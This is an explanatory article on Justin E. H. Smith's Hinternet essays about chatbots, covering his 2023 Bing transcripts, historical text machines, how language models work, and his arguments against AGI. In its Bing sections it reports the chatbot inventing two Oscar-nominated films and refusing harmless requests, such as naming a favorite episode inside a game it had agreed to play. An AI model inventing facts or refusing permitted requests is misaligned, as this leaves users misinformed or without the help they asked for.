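# Justin E. H. Smith's Hinternet essays on large language models and machine-generated writing

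## Smith, his newsletter and older machines for producing text

Justin E. H. Smith is an American historian of philosophy who works in Paris and now signs as Justin Smith-Ruiu. He specializes in the early modern period, roughly the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and has written at length on G. W. Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician who also designed calculating machines. In 2022 he published *The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is*, in which he traces the internet's history to long before electronic computers.

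Since 2023 Smith has written repeatedly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs are trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which also enables them to produce text. Smith has published long transcripts of his conversations with chatbots and has argued that they do not think. He has also argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible, defining it as an AI system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In 2025 he added that using chatbots makes people smarter, which is an odd claim to make alongside the others.

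### A newsletter with invented authors

Most of this work appeared in The Hinternet, Smith's Substack newsletter, which now has other contributors, a summer school and a $10,000 essay prize. It also has a fictional staff. Its essays move between argument and satire, often without warning, so a statement in them may be Smith's opinion or a pose.

The Hinternet's *In Chains* shows how hard it can be to tell whether Smith is writing as himself. It opens with a disclaimer in which the editorial board claims that Smith was in no condition to face another semester, so it knocked him out with chloroform and stored him in a suspension chamber. A silicone robot teaches his classes, and a buggy program called the HEB-bot is supposed to write the newsletter in a collective voice but keeps slipping into Smith's. The editors want his share below 10 percent, but their "voice detector" later reads 93. The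 several pages between the disclaimer and that reading discuss Wendell Berry, fast-food chains and Caribbean music. They would pass for a sincere essay by Smith, except that the narrator is briefly a girl from Wales.

In the Hinternet's *ChatGPT-5: A Review*, the narrator asks ChatGPT to play an "edgelord", someone who tries to shock people online. It refuses, then agrees to explain ionization in that style. This exchange could be genuine, but a page later the narrator asks the program to recall their afternoon together at the gym, and it calls him "my meat-self". The piece doesn't mark where the invention starts, so it is poor evidence of what GPT-5 could do.

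The argumentative essays can more safely be read as Smith's sincere views. In The Hinternet's *"AGI" Is Impossible: Objections and Replies*, he answers his critics and admits that he left a word out of a definition, but keeps his position. But even his first essay on chatbots starts from a plan, entertained "half-facetiously", to automate his own newsletter.

The main pieces, in order:

- October 2022: "Boogaloo" includes an early version of the mechanical Smith, or what *In Chains* describes as its close cousin. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month.
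- Spring 2023: The Hinternet's *GPT-4 Is Really Quite Stupid* prints Smith's conversations with Bing, Microsoft's chatbot of that year, built on OpenAI's model GPT-4. The model was new. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can’t Reason*, dates its release to March 2023 and describes it as a very substantial improvement on its predecessor, though he doubts that it can reason.
- A few weeks later: The Hinternet's *Cull the Robo-Dogs, Cherish the Dirt-Clods* responds to readers who thought Smith should treat the chatbot as if it were rational. Everything after the opening is for subscribers.
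- July 12, 2024: Smith-Ruiu (2024), in *“A Series of Small Apocalypses” Out Now in Liberties*, announces a long essay on the "real" threat of AI in the journal *Liberties*. Subscribers also get the transcript of a very long exchange with ChatGPT about a brand of margarine.
- Spring 2025: two essays argue that AGI is impossible. Neither carries a date here, but The Hinternet's *Sitemap* (2025), which runs from newest to oldest, puts both well before the June obituary of the musician Brian Wilson.
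- June 29, 2025: Smith-Ruiu (2025), in *AI Is Making Us Smarter*, describes a cognitive revolution already under way in human minds. For subscribers he attaches more than 500 pages of one month's exchanges with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot.
- August 2025 or soon after: the mock review of ChatGPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, as Sternlicht (2025), in *Here’s everything in GPT-5 that’s new and different*, reported that day.
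- September 2026: *In Chains*.

### Llull's wheel

A combinatorial text machine is a device or procedure that makes statements by combining items from a fixed stock according to rules. People designed such procedures centuries before anyone built a computer. The most famous early example comes from Ramon Llull, a Majorcan philosopher and mystic who died around 1316.

Llull wanted a tool that would convert people to Christianity by argument. *“Let us Calculate!” Leibniz, Llull, and the Computational Imagination* (Gray, 2016) describes his *Ars magna* of 1308, which starts from eighteen principles, including goodness, greatness, eternity, difference and concordance. Definitions, rules and figures guide the user through permutations of these principles to produce questions such as "Can goodness be great without concordance?" Llull drew on the *zairja*, a medieval Arabic technique for calculating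 answers from letters.

Some of Llull's figures were concentric rings that the user could turn. A small version with three rings of four terms is enough to show the principle:

| Ring | Terms |
|---|---|
| Outer | goodness, greatness, eternity, wisdom |
| Middle | difference, concordance, contrariety, equality |
| Inner | power, will, truth, glory |

If the wheel is read as "Is there [middle] between [outer] and [inner]?", lining up goodness, concordance and truth gives the question "Is there concordance between goodness and truth?" Turning the inner ring one place replaces truth with glory. Each setting shows four questions, one along each spoke. The two inner rings have 4 × 4 = 16 settings against the outer one, so the wheel yields 16 × 4 = 64 questions. Three rings with all eighteen principles on each would yield 18³, or 5,832.

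Whoever makes the wheel chooses the terms and the sentence frame by hand. The wheel then produces combinations without ranking them, so "Is there equality between eternity and will?" comes up as readily as a question a theologian might care about. The user has to work out which questions are worth asking and what the answers are.

### Leibniz's alphabet and Swift's engine

Leibniz thought the answers could come from calculation too. Gray explains that his 1666 dissertation on the art of combinations took from Llull the ideas that complex concepts break down into basic ones and that a method could combine the basic ones without error. Leibniz was less impressed by Llull's list of categories. He believed that with the right list, an "alphabet of human thought", and a universal language to write it in, two people in a dispute could calculate who was right.

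In papers of 1679 Leibniz tried doing this with numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", traditionally defined as "rational animal", is 2 × 3 = 6. "Every human is an animal" is then true because 6 divides by 2, and anyone can check it without thinking about humans or animals. The arithmetic is sound, but someone has to decide which concepts are basic and give each a number, and Leibniz never completed this alphabet. In 1714, two years before his death, he still regretted that he had not got further.

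Jonathan Swift made fun of machine-written text in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726). In the city of Lagado, Gulliver meets a professor with an engine meant to let anybody write books on philosophy, poetry or law without talent or study. It is a frame twenty feet square, full of small wooden blocks on wires, and the blocks carry every word of the language in all its forms. Forty pupils turn iron handles around the edges to rearrange the words. Then thirty-six of them search the lines for three or four words that might make part of a sentence, and dictate what they find to the other four.

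The joke is good partly because the frame only shuffles words and leaves all the work of telling sense from nonsense to the pupils, who can do it because they already know the language. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a trillion four-word strings, nearly all of them gibberish.

Later writers took up the procedures that Swift ridiculed. Gray mentions Oulipo, a French group that writes under formal constraints, and also connects Llull's and Leibniz's projects to machine learning. Smith makes the Oulipo connection himself in The Hinternet's first essay on Bing. He asks the chatbot for a text in which every sixth letter is the Cyrillic ы, hoping for something like Georges Perec's novel without the letter *e*, but Bing's text doesn't follow the rule. He also calls his computer a "domestic reckoning engine", a phrase close to the title of a chapter in his 2022 book, "The Reckoning Engine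 and the Thinking Machine". In the essay he compares Bing to a search engine that reads its top results aloud and to the California tax authority's automated phone line, but not to Llull's wheel or Swift's frame.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Take the words "As I pondered these weighty". With made-up numbers, the model's output might look like this:

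| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| questions | 0.80 |
| matters | 0.12 |
| issues | 0.05 |
| all other tokens together | 0.03 |

The program then picks one token. It can take the most likely token every time, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case it picks "questions" about 80 times in 100. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. If a comma then has probability 0.60, the chance of getting "questions" followed by a comma is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The program produces an entire essay this way, one token at a time.

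A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely words. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and "questions" is 16 times as likely as "issues". At T = 2 the ratio falls to the square root of 16, which is 4. Higher temperatures make stock phrases less dominant but cause more mistakes.

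Bing produced the phrase "As I pondered these weighty questions" for Smith, who told it that the sentence belonged in an undergraduate term paper. A cliché is by definition a common continuation, so a procedure that favors common continuations should produce clichés unless something counteracts this tendency.

The probabilities come from training. The program takes a passage from its training text, predicts the next token and compares the prediction with the token that follows. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, which is about 0.22 for a probability of 0.80 and about 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. The program then adjusts its internal numbers (a large model has billions) so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*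 describes the result as a mapping from a sequence of words to its most likely continuation, given the patterns in the training data.

The main difference from Llull's wheel is where the terms and rules come from. Llull chose both by hand. A language model's vocabulary is also fixed once training begins, but a program compiles it from the frequencies of letter sequences in text. The model learns from the written record which tokens tend to follow which, without anyone writing a rule that prefers "questions" to "issues". In Swift's terms, training does the job of the thirty-six pupils, which is possible because they and people like them have left so many sentences behind. Nothing here corresponds to the guarantee of truth Leibniz hoped for, since a false sentence that many people have written can be a very likely continuation.

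### Fine-tuning and the chatbot's manner

A model with only this first training isn't yet a chatbot. Given a question, it may continue with three more, as if completing a quiz. Developers therefore add fine-tuning, further training that shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses and how it describes itself. Typically, people write example answers for it to learn from, then compare pairs of its outputs, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Companies also place hidden instructions before each conversation.

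Smith's transcripts contain repeated statements from Bing that "as an AI language model" it has no preferences or feelings. These statements most plausibly come from fine-tuning and instructions rather than introspection. Prediction from human writing alone would not tend to produce them, since people writing in the first person usually do have preferences. A company that wanted a chattier persona could have trained the model to give the opposite answer.

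*You've never talked to a language model* (2023), a blog post from the weeks when Bing's chatbot was first in the news, goes further and says it is a category error to think there is any entity on the other side of the chat. On this view, the user and the program are extending a single document in which one of the characters is a helpful assistant. That is a fair description of the mechanics, but it doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether the assistant counts as someone to talk to, since fine-tuning can make that character stable across millions of conversations.

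Since about 2024, developers have supplemented training on existing text with long stages of trial and error on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming. "The most likely continuation" describes the GPT-4 of Smith's first transcripts better than it describes the models of 2026.

### Clever Hans

A different kind of precedent was Hans, a stallion that Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. In an example Poundstone gives in *Horse sense about AI*, Hans was asked for the date of the following Friday if the eighth of the month was a Tuesday, and he tapped eleven times.

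The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that the horse was picking up cues from his questioners. He varied whether Hans could see the person asking and whether that person knew the answer. Pfungst established in 1907, according to Countryfile's *He can do almost everything but talk*, that Hans was right only when the questioner knew the answer. Questioners were unknowingly signalling him to start and stop through tiny changes in posture and expression.

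The Hinternet published an essay on the horse in 2025, but Smith didn't write it. Mike Rowe did, in *Horse Sense*, a summer school project that begins as history and drifts into fiction. Rowe sends Hans to the First World War, relying on documents that appear to be invented, and one footnote cites a translation dated 2027. The essay never mentions AI, so any parallel between Hans and chatbots has to come from elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers have long used the horse's name for programs that reach right answers through accidental cues in their data.

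The parallel with Hans only partly fits Smith's conversations with Bing. When Smith complained that a draft had no literary references and suggested Henry James, Pliny the Elder and Francis Mercury van Helmont, the next draft contained those three and no others. In that case, Smith supplied the answer himself. But Bing also gave the run of *The Love Boat*, an American television comedy, as nine seasons from 1977 to 1986. Smith had not typed those dates, and Bing, unlike Hans, could not see his questioner's face.

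## Imitation and understanding in the 2023 conversations with Bing

Smith first used Bing to see whether it could write The Hinternet for him. A friend had just shown him a GPT-4 text in the style of *In Search of the Third Bird*, a work of mock scholarship they had collaborated on. Smith admits at the start of *GPT-4 Is Really Quite Stupid* that the imitation was convincing, given "enough careful instructions and parameters". His own attempts went badly. He then tested what Bing could understand, in that essay and in The Hinternet's *My Dinners with GPT-4* (2023), a set of six long transcripts from about the same time.

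### The five conditions

Smith's first prompt asked for a text that met five conditions:

- It is a parody of Dante's *Inferno*.
- The narrator is an elderly Oxycontin addict.
- The language is Sakha, also called Yakut, a Turkic language of northeastern Siberia.
- It contains at least four well-hidden references to *The Love Boat*.
- Every sixth letter is the Cyrillic ы.

Bing replied with one long sentence. Smith complains that it did not follow the letter rule, used a "mock Kyrgyz" instead of Sakha, and named *The Love Boat* outright where he wanted allusions. Bing also failed to meet the other two conditions, which Smith covers only with "And so on". Much of the sentence is a garbled translation of his own instructions. It describes a Dante parody told through the eyes of an Oxycontin addict, but it contains no parody and no addict speaks in it.

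The output breaks the letter rule. It begins "Ынферно махадары Данте пародиясы, алыскан". Not counting spaces and punctuation, letters 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 are н, д, н, о and а instead of ы, which appears at positions 1, 15, 29 and 32.

This failure is weak evidence about understanding, because a language model works on tokens and doesn't directly receive the letters inside a word, which makes them hard to count. The failure in Sakha is probably due to the small amount of Sakha text available for training. Smith expects readers to call the Sakha condition unfair. He replies that he found enough material on the internet to learn the language himself, so a machine could too, and that companies prefer to keep users on subjects like the Academy Awards. If he's right, the failure results from what companies chose to train for and doesn't show what a language model is unable to learn.

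### Four drafts about the Academy Awards

Smith then gave Bing an easier task, asking it to read his newsletter and write about the 2023 Academy Awards in his style. Bing agreed, but its drafts show no sign that it had access to any of his essays.

| Draft | What Smith asked for | What Bing produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humor, autobiography, literature and the history of philosophy | Six paragraphs on celebrity and spectacle, naming no author |
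| 2 | Odder phrasing, more humor, literary references | Much the same essay, still naming no author |
| 3 | Henry James, Pliny the Elder and Francis Mercury van Helmont, applied to nominated films | All three names, and two films that were not nominees |
| 4 | Memories of childhood and love, woven into draft 3 | A seaside childhood and some vague lost loves; the three authors are gone but both films remain |

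The films are "The Sea and the Volcano" and "The Alchemist's Daughter". Neither was nominated in any category in 2023, and Bing appears to have invented both titles to suit Pliny, who died in the eruption of Vesuvius, and van Helmont, who wrote on alchemy. One real nominee, the documentary *Fire of Love*, would have suited Pliny, since it is about two volcanologists who died in an eruption. But most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so without a web search it had no list of nominees. The same draft includes a genuine quotation from Henry James on why novels exist, but nothing in the prose indicates that the quotation is real and the films are not.

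Smith doesn't mention that the films are invented, and he told Bing that this draft was "getting better". He gave the next one a D-. It sounded to him like the work of a middling undergraduate who follows rules and repeats clichés without feeling for writing. He told Bing to study his essays, and the experiment ended with Bing's promise to do so.

This is a weak test of imitation. Smith printed results from only one product and judged them himself, knowing that a machine had written them and was meant to sound like him. No human writer attempted the same task. He later tells Bing that he has found other models much more interesting to talk to, but he doesn't print those conversations. His friend's single success is also better evidence of what GPT-4 could do than Smith's few failures, which don't show that the task was impossible.

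There is some doubt about which product Smith was using. Microsoft promoted its new Bing chatbot as able to search the web, but the speaker labelled BING says it can't browse the internet. It also cites OpenAI's guidelines, not Microsoft's, when it declines to write a poem. Chatbots are unreliable about their own abilities, so this isn't proof, but at least some of the transcripts may come from ChatGPT, whose free version then ran on an older model than Bing's.

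### A favorite episode of *The Love Boat*

After the imitation was abandoned, Smith asked Bing for its favorite episode of *The Love Boat*. Bing replied that it had no preferences. When he asked what it would say if it had to imitate a person with a favorite, it immediately chose "The Captain and the Lady", praised the theme song and reminded him that it had no feelings.

Smith called this a good answer and asked why Bing hadn't given it at first. Later he asked it to pretend to be a conscious human for three questions. It agreed, then told him three times in a row that as a language model it had no favorite episode. Smith asked for a favorite six times in all, and Bing named one only once.

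Smith took the refusals as a sign of the program's limits, but Bing had already done what he wanted, so it can't have lacked the ability. Its developers had trained it to deny having preferences, and a question about "your favorite" triggered the denial even inside a game it had agreed to play. This defect in Bing's manner is real and made it very annoying to talk to, but a small change of wording was enough to get around it.

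### Who wrote the *Hatata*?

A harder test, from Smith's own field, concerned the *Hatata*, a philosophical treatise in Ge'ez, the classical language of Ethiopia. Its stated author is Zera Yaqob, a seventeenth-century Ethiopian philosopher, but some scholars think it was written by Giusto d'Urbino, an Italian Capuchin missionary who lived in Ethiopia in the nineteenth century.

Bing could describe the *Hatata* and the scholarly dispute over whether Zera Yaqob had existed, but it replied that it didn't know of Giusto d'Urbino. When Smith offered another spelling, it described a fifteenth-century painter. When Smith said the man was a missionary, it repeated that it didn't know of him, then produced a short biography with two doubtful book titles. Smith pointed out that if Zera Yaqob didn't write the texts, somebody else did, and asked whether Bing could guess who from his questions so far.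 It replied that it couldn't speculate.

Most people following the conversation would have guessed, because Smith had raised a disputed authorship and then asked repeatedly about one obscure missionary. Trained caution may explain part of this failure too, since Bing said it couldn't "engage in conjecture". But unlike the *Love Boat* exchange, this one contains no successful answer to show that Bing had the ability.

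Smith then offered to supply the Ge'ez text. Bing had said it could write Ge'ez, but now it said it couldn't read or study a text in any language. Its earlier sample of Ge'ez is largely in Amharic, a modern Ethiopian language, and doesn't match the translation Bing gave. Smith finally asked what Bing's human-like responses were good for if they couldn't add to "the sum total of knowledge". Bing suggested companionship and translation, among other things.

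### Smith's argument about understanding

The most philosophical exchange began with Smith asking whether goats look evil. Bing replied that some cultures think so, but that such beliefs aren't necessarily based on "objective reality". Smith asked how it had access to objective reality. Bing said that it had none beyond its training data, and that it couldn't directly verify that data. Smith replied that Bing therefore couldn't understand the difference between cultural beliefs and objective reality, though it had claimed to.

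Bing then said that "our" understanding of reality rests on experience and consciousness. When asked whether it was pretending to be human, it explained that "our" covered both humans and AI systems because both rely on perception, though it had just said that it had no experiences.

Smith doesn't set out a formal argument, but his questions suggest this one:

1. The model has only text.
2. It can't check the text against the world.
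3. It reports that it has no inner states.
4. Therefore it doesn't understand what it says.

The conclusion follows only if understanding requires contact with the world or experience of one's own. Smith gets Bing to agree to something like this but doesn't argue for it.

Bing, as Smith used it, had only text. Many current models also take in images and sound, and can run programs and read the results. But even in 2023, the text came from people dealing with the world, and their writing contains a good deal of information about it. A program can't get far in predicting what people write about volcanoes without picking up some facts about volcanoes. How much a model can learn this way is an empirical question, and pointing out that Bing had only text doesn't settle it.

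Smith too quickly treats Bing's inability to verify its training data as evidence that it didn't grasp the difference between a belief and a fact. Someone can know exactly what a forged banknote is and still be unable to tell one from a real note. People also take most of what they know from texts they never check. Smith's point is stronger as a claim about correcting errors. He can look at the manuscripts of the *Hatata* in the national library in Paris and change his mind, whereas Bing, according to its own replies, couldn't even read a copy he gave it.

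Bing's statements about itself are the weakest evidence, since they most likely come from fine-tuning. Smith objects that it says "I'm sorry" and "happy" while denying that it has feelings, but the apologies and the denials are both trained habits, so the contradiction is not evidence of what, if anything, is happening inside Bing. He also can't easily use the denials as testimony, because if Bing doesn't understand what it says, it doesn't understand "I have no inner states" either.

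The argument therefore doesn't prove that Bing understood nothing. The *Hatata* conversation supports Smith better than the premises do, because Bing had the relevant facts available and didn't connect them.

### Can there be meaning without a speaker?

A different reply to Smith accepts that the model has only text but denies that this makes its words meaningless. Leif Weatherby makes this case in *Language Machines* (2025), and the political scientist Henry Farrell explains it in a review, *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025). Weatherby draws on structuralism, a school of linguistics and literary theory in which a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. A language model learns these relations from an enormous record of how people use words, and it produces recognizable language without any other connection to the world. Weatherby concludes that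 reference, the link between words and things in the world, can't be as basic to meaning as most theories suppose.

Smith's explanation for mistakes like Bing's is that when little has been written about a subject, a model falls back on what people usually say about related ones. He found that a model could summarize Adorno and Horkheimer's *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which thousands of people have discussed, but went wrong on a colleague's book about Adorno and mathematics. His explanation fits the *Hatata* conversation well, where Bing supplied a painter, since far more people have written about Italian painters than about Giusto d'Urbino.

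But Weatherby's views lend little support to the claim that Bing understood Smith. He holds that producing language and being intelligent are entirely separate, and that a language model can no more acquire goals than English can. He also holds that a model can write poetry, by which he means language in new forms, but that only a person can write a poem, because a poem needs an intention.

A commenter on Farrell's review goes further, arguing that a person who writes a novel is trying to convey something. A reader may find a message in a machine's novel, the commenter writes, "but the sender had nothing to say". On this view, patterns of use aren't enough for meaning unless a speaker is using them for some purpose.

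Philosophers of language distinguish what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. Anyone can understand and check the sentence "The film drew on Pliny's account of Vesuvius", and it's false whether a critic or a chatbot produced it. Weatherby's reply works for sentence meaning, but the rejoinder concerns speaker meaning, as does Smith's complaint that the essay in his style had no feeling behind it. Smith may be right that nobody meant anything by the four drafts, but he could grade them only because the drafts themselves still mean something.

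### Imitating authors since 2023

At the end of his essay, Smith predicted that for at least another generation humans would be alone in "dwelling" in language, a phrase he takes from Heidegger. He made exceptions for prairie dogs, bats and one whale. As a forecast about style, the prediction failed after about two and a half years.

Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) ran a much better version of his experiment in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Writers from master's programs in creative writing imitated well-known authors, with three human imitations for each author. The researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o to do the same, and also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the authors' books. Readers compared passages without knowing who or what had written them. Expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations to the prompted ones, but preferred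 the fine-tuned model's imitations to the human ones.

Smith had only prompted Bing, and the first result supports his judgment of its imitations, since prompted models still wrote worse imitations a generation later. The second result shows that he was wrong to treat this as a limit of language models in general. However, the passages were short, and writing a good page in someone's style is very different from writing an essay with something new to say.

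The typical faults of machine prose have also changed. In *ERROR MESSAGE* (2026), Chandler Klang Smith looks back at fiction that writers made with early models, which appealed because it went wrong in strange ways. In Vauhini Vara's "Ghosts" (2021), GPT-3 gets stuck repeating that the narrator is a ghost in a spaceship. Klang Smith believed a more recent novel was machine-written because of its caution, abstraction and filler. Bing's Academy Awards drafts already belong to this blander period.

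Readers who think they recognize machine-generated writing can be wrong, as a dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize showed. In May the magazine *Granta* published the regional winners, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Readers accused him of using AI. Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) reports that the detection program Pangram flagged his story and those of two other writers as at least partly machine-made, and that *Granta* stopped publishing the prize's winners. The Commonwealth Foundation then examined the writers' drafts, notes and timestamped files. It concluded that none of the winning stories had involved AI, and Nazir won the overall prize (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026).

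NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) covers similar allegations against Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, the winner of the Caine Prize, who has also been cleared. All the writers accused in this year's scandals were nonwhite, which has raised questions about bias. Kejera argues that detectors are unreliable and biased against writers of "non-standard" English. Nazir was cleared by a record of how he had worked, which close reading could not have supplied.

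### Adding to the sum of knowledge

Smith's question about what chatbots could add to knowledge now has a much better answer than the one Bing gave him. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is at most a constant times √*x* · ln *x*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

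The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the right statement, dozens of people compiled it, and several independent checking programs accepted it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also found no errors in his own checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

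Claude had help with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge steering the search from a simpler setting, with Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude is also a very different system from the one Smith tested, and Smith allowed for later improvement when he told Bing, "Perhaps a few years from now you will be more impressive".

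The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis challenges the view that adding to knowledge requires understanding. It ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out for people. Torres (2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes's prediction that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it, in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Rubinstein has since written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it leaves thirteen steps unproved and relies on the Lean code for them. So even if Smith is right that language models understand nothing, he could be wrong about what they can contribute.

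His own request remains harder in one respect, because no program can automatically reject a bad theory about who wrote the *Hatata*. Scholars have to weigh the manuscripts, the language and the missionary's letters, and they still disagree. In mathematics, Lean can automatically reject a bad step in a proof, so a person and a model can try an enormous number of ideas and keep the ones that work.

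## Why Smith calls artificial general intelligence impossible

Smith's first essay on artificial general intelligence, *"AGI" Is Impossible*, came out in The Hinternet (2025) that spring. It begins with the practical complaint that ChatGPT was very good at polishing his translations from Russian and Latin but little use for Chuvash or Karakalpak, two Turkic languages. It repeated what he had just told it, or gave him Turkish examples and presented them as Chuvash or Karakalpak. DeepSeek was already much better with the smaller languages of Inner Asia.

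These failures show that ChatGPT wasn't an AGI in March 2025, which few people would dispute. Smith argues that no later system could be one either.

### The argument from small languages

He takes his definition of AGI from ChatGPT itself, and the argument built on it can be set out like this:

1. An AGI can perform any intellectual task that a human can.
2. Speaking any variety of any language is such a task, however few people speak it.
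3. The varieties have no natural lower limit. Below Karakalpak there is one village's speech, and below that one household's.
4. No system covers them all.
5. So AGI is impossible, unless somebody simply declares that it has arrived by deciding which tasks count.

About 870,000 people speak Karakalpak, mostly in one province of Uzbekistan, and no sharp boundary separates it from its closest relatives. Smith imagines a village where nobody has ever settled whether the inhabitants speak Karakalpak or something else, and they get by without a name for their language. Smith argues that since they can all speak it, speaking it is a task humans can do, and an AI that can't help him analyze it isn't fully general.

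Smith argues that even if engineers could quickly adapt the AI to the village, that wouldn't make it general, because there will always be another village. If adaptability were enough, he says, a system that knew only English would already be an AGI, because engineers could adapt it to Russian. Russian has dictionaries, schools and an imperial history behind it, but he insists that tasks don't become "more real" because more people perform them.

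This is a good answer if engineers do the adapting, but not if the system could learn the village's speech on its own by listening and asking questions. A program that needs new training for every village is less general than one that needs only an afternoon with the villagers, and Smith's first essay doesn't distinguish between them.

Smith's claim that named languages are partly the work of institutions holds up well. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) needed a rule for what to count as a language when they built the 1,600-language translation system described in *Omnilingual MT*. They write that they "arbitrarily" started from whatever has its own code in an international standard, and they admit that speakers don't always divide languages the same way. One of Smith's readers cites the historian Eugen Weber's figure that half of France's citizens did not speak French as their first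 language at the end of the nineteenth century.

### "Bow", "cleepy" and grooming at a distance

The smallest varieties in the essay have only two or three speakers. Five-year-old twins, riding through farmland with their mother, start calling cows "bows". She is annoyed or delighted, her face changes as they hoped, and they keep using the word. In the other example, lovers falling asleep say "I'm cleepy" instead of "I'm sleepy".

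Smith argues that translation misses what these words do. Translating them as "I'm sleepy, and I love you" is wrong, because the lover wasn't asserting two facts, and a touch or a breath could have communicated the second part just as well. He compares this to the translation of a French advertisement for sour pink candy, whose slogan was "Ça Pink!", a pun on *ça pique* ("it stings"). French law required a translation in small print, so the advertisers explained that the candy stings and is pink, which ruined the joke.

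He classes the lovers' affection as metacommunication, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's term for signals that frame a relationship rather than state facts. The usual example is a playful nip between two dogs, which looks like a bite but signals that they are playing.

Smith suspects that most language is like this, and supports the idea with a theory about how language began. Many primates maintain their social bonds by grooming each other. On this theory, our ancestors learned to maintain these bonds with their voices, which let them reassure each other without touching. Keeping records and making contracts came much later. Smith calls these practices "spandrels", a term biologists borrowed from architecture for a feature that arises as a by-product.

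The theory supports him less than he suggests. Robin Dunbar, the psychologist who made it famous in the 1990s, gave a central role to gossip, which is full of information about who did what to whom. Even if the first speech carried no information, we couldn't infer from that what people mostly use speech for now. Smith also claims that bonding is still its most common use, but his evidence is the twins and the lovers, not a count of what people say in a day. He hedges, writing that he is "tempted to hypothesize" it, and adds that his point doesn't depend on the details of the theory.

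These examples also don't fit well in an argument about small languages. "Bow" and "cleepy" are easy to learn, and anyone who has heard the rule once can apply it, including a chatbot. An outsider can't get the same look from the twins' mother, but neither can the neighbor's child, because that depends on being her son, which isn't a skill anyone can acquire. So the essay contains two arguments. One is that there are too many varieties of language to cover, and the other is that much of what people do with language isn't a task in the relevant sense.

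### The exception for neural implants

Smith allows one way AGI could exist, which he calls the least desirable. If recording devices were everywhere and implants transmitted what was happening in people's brains, an AI would know the rules of every private game as soon as the players did, and could "play along". He expects that such a permanent third party would weaken or destroy the bonds the games exist to maintain.

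This exception undermines the word "impossible" in the title. If enough surveillance would produce AGI, the obstacle is a lack of access to people's lives rather than an inherent limit of machines. Words like "bow" wouldn't require implants, since a phone in the car would pick them up. Implants would help with unexpressed feelings, but other people have no direct access to those either.

The exception also fits badly with the theory of metacommunication. Smith says that the lovers' signals have no propositional content and that treating human beings as information systems leaves out what matters most. But an implant only gives a machine more information. Either that is enough for the machine to join in, and the information-processing picture is closer to the truth than Smith wants it to be, or it isn't enough, and there is no exception.

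### Two objections and Smith's replies

In the follow-up essay in The Hinternet, Smith takes up the objection that an AGI need not already know everything humans know. He now thinks its defenders should define AGI as a system that could in principle learn to do every kind of intellectual work humans can do. Such a system wouldn't have to know Karakalpak already, but when it first encountered the language, it would have to work out the sounds and grammar and learn to communicate, as a human linguist might. The same would go for speech used only in a single bedroom, or the secret rites of a healer in the mountains of Madagascar.

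Smith writes "Alright, fine" and gives no argument that a system of this kind is impossible. He asks why people don't consistently say that this is what they mean, and answers that the vagueness is ideological. He says it lets them think only of office workers' tasks, and so treat the man filling in Excel files, rather than the healer, as a model human being.

Some people did say clearly what AGI means. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, sort definitions of AGI into eight families, one of which is based on the ability to learn new tasks. They trace that one to Alan Turing's suggestion in 1950 that it might be wiser to build a childlike machine and educate it. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term in 2007, wrote of solving general problems "in the same sense that a human can". Researchers also disagree openly about what AGI means, which explains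 the vagueness more simply than ideology does.

Smith's charge is much fairer when applied to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". That definition covers spreadsheet work but very probably not the healer's. But OpenAI states this restriction openly, so it is hardly equivocating.

The second objection is that Smith's original definition covered only intellectual tasks, and that he had dropped the word "intellectual" by the time he reached the examples of the twins and the lovers. He admits this and says he can "only double down". He argues that people wish to become famous, to have sex, or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong, not to perform intellectual tasks. He points to Aaryan Shukla, a boy who was visibly nervous and joyful just after winning a world competition for adding four-digit numbers at speed. Smith argues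 that hormones had as much to do with the performance as neurons did.

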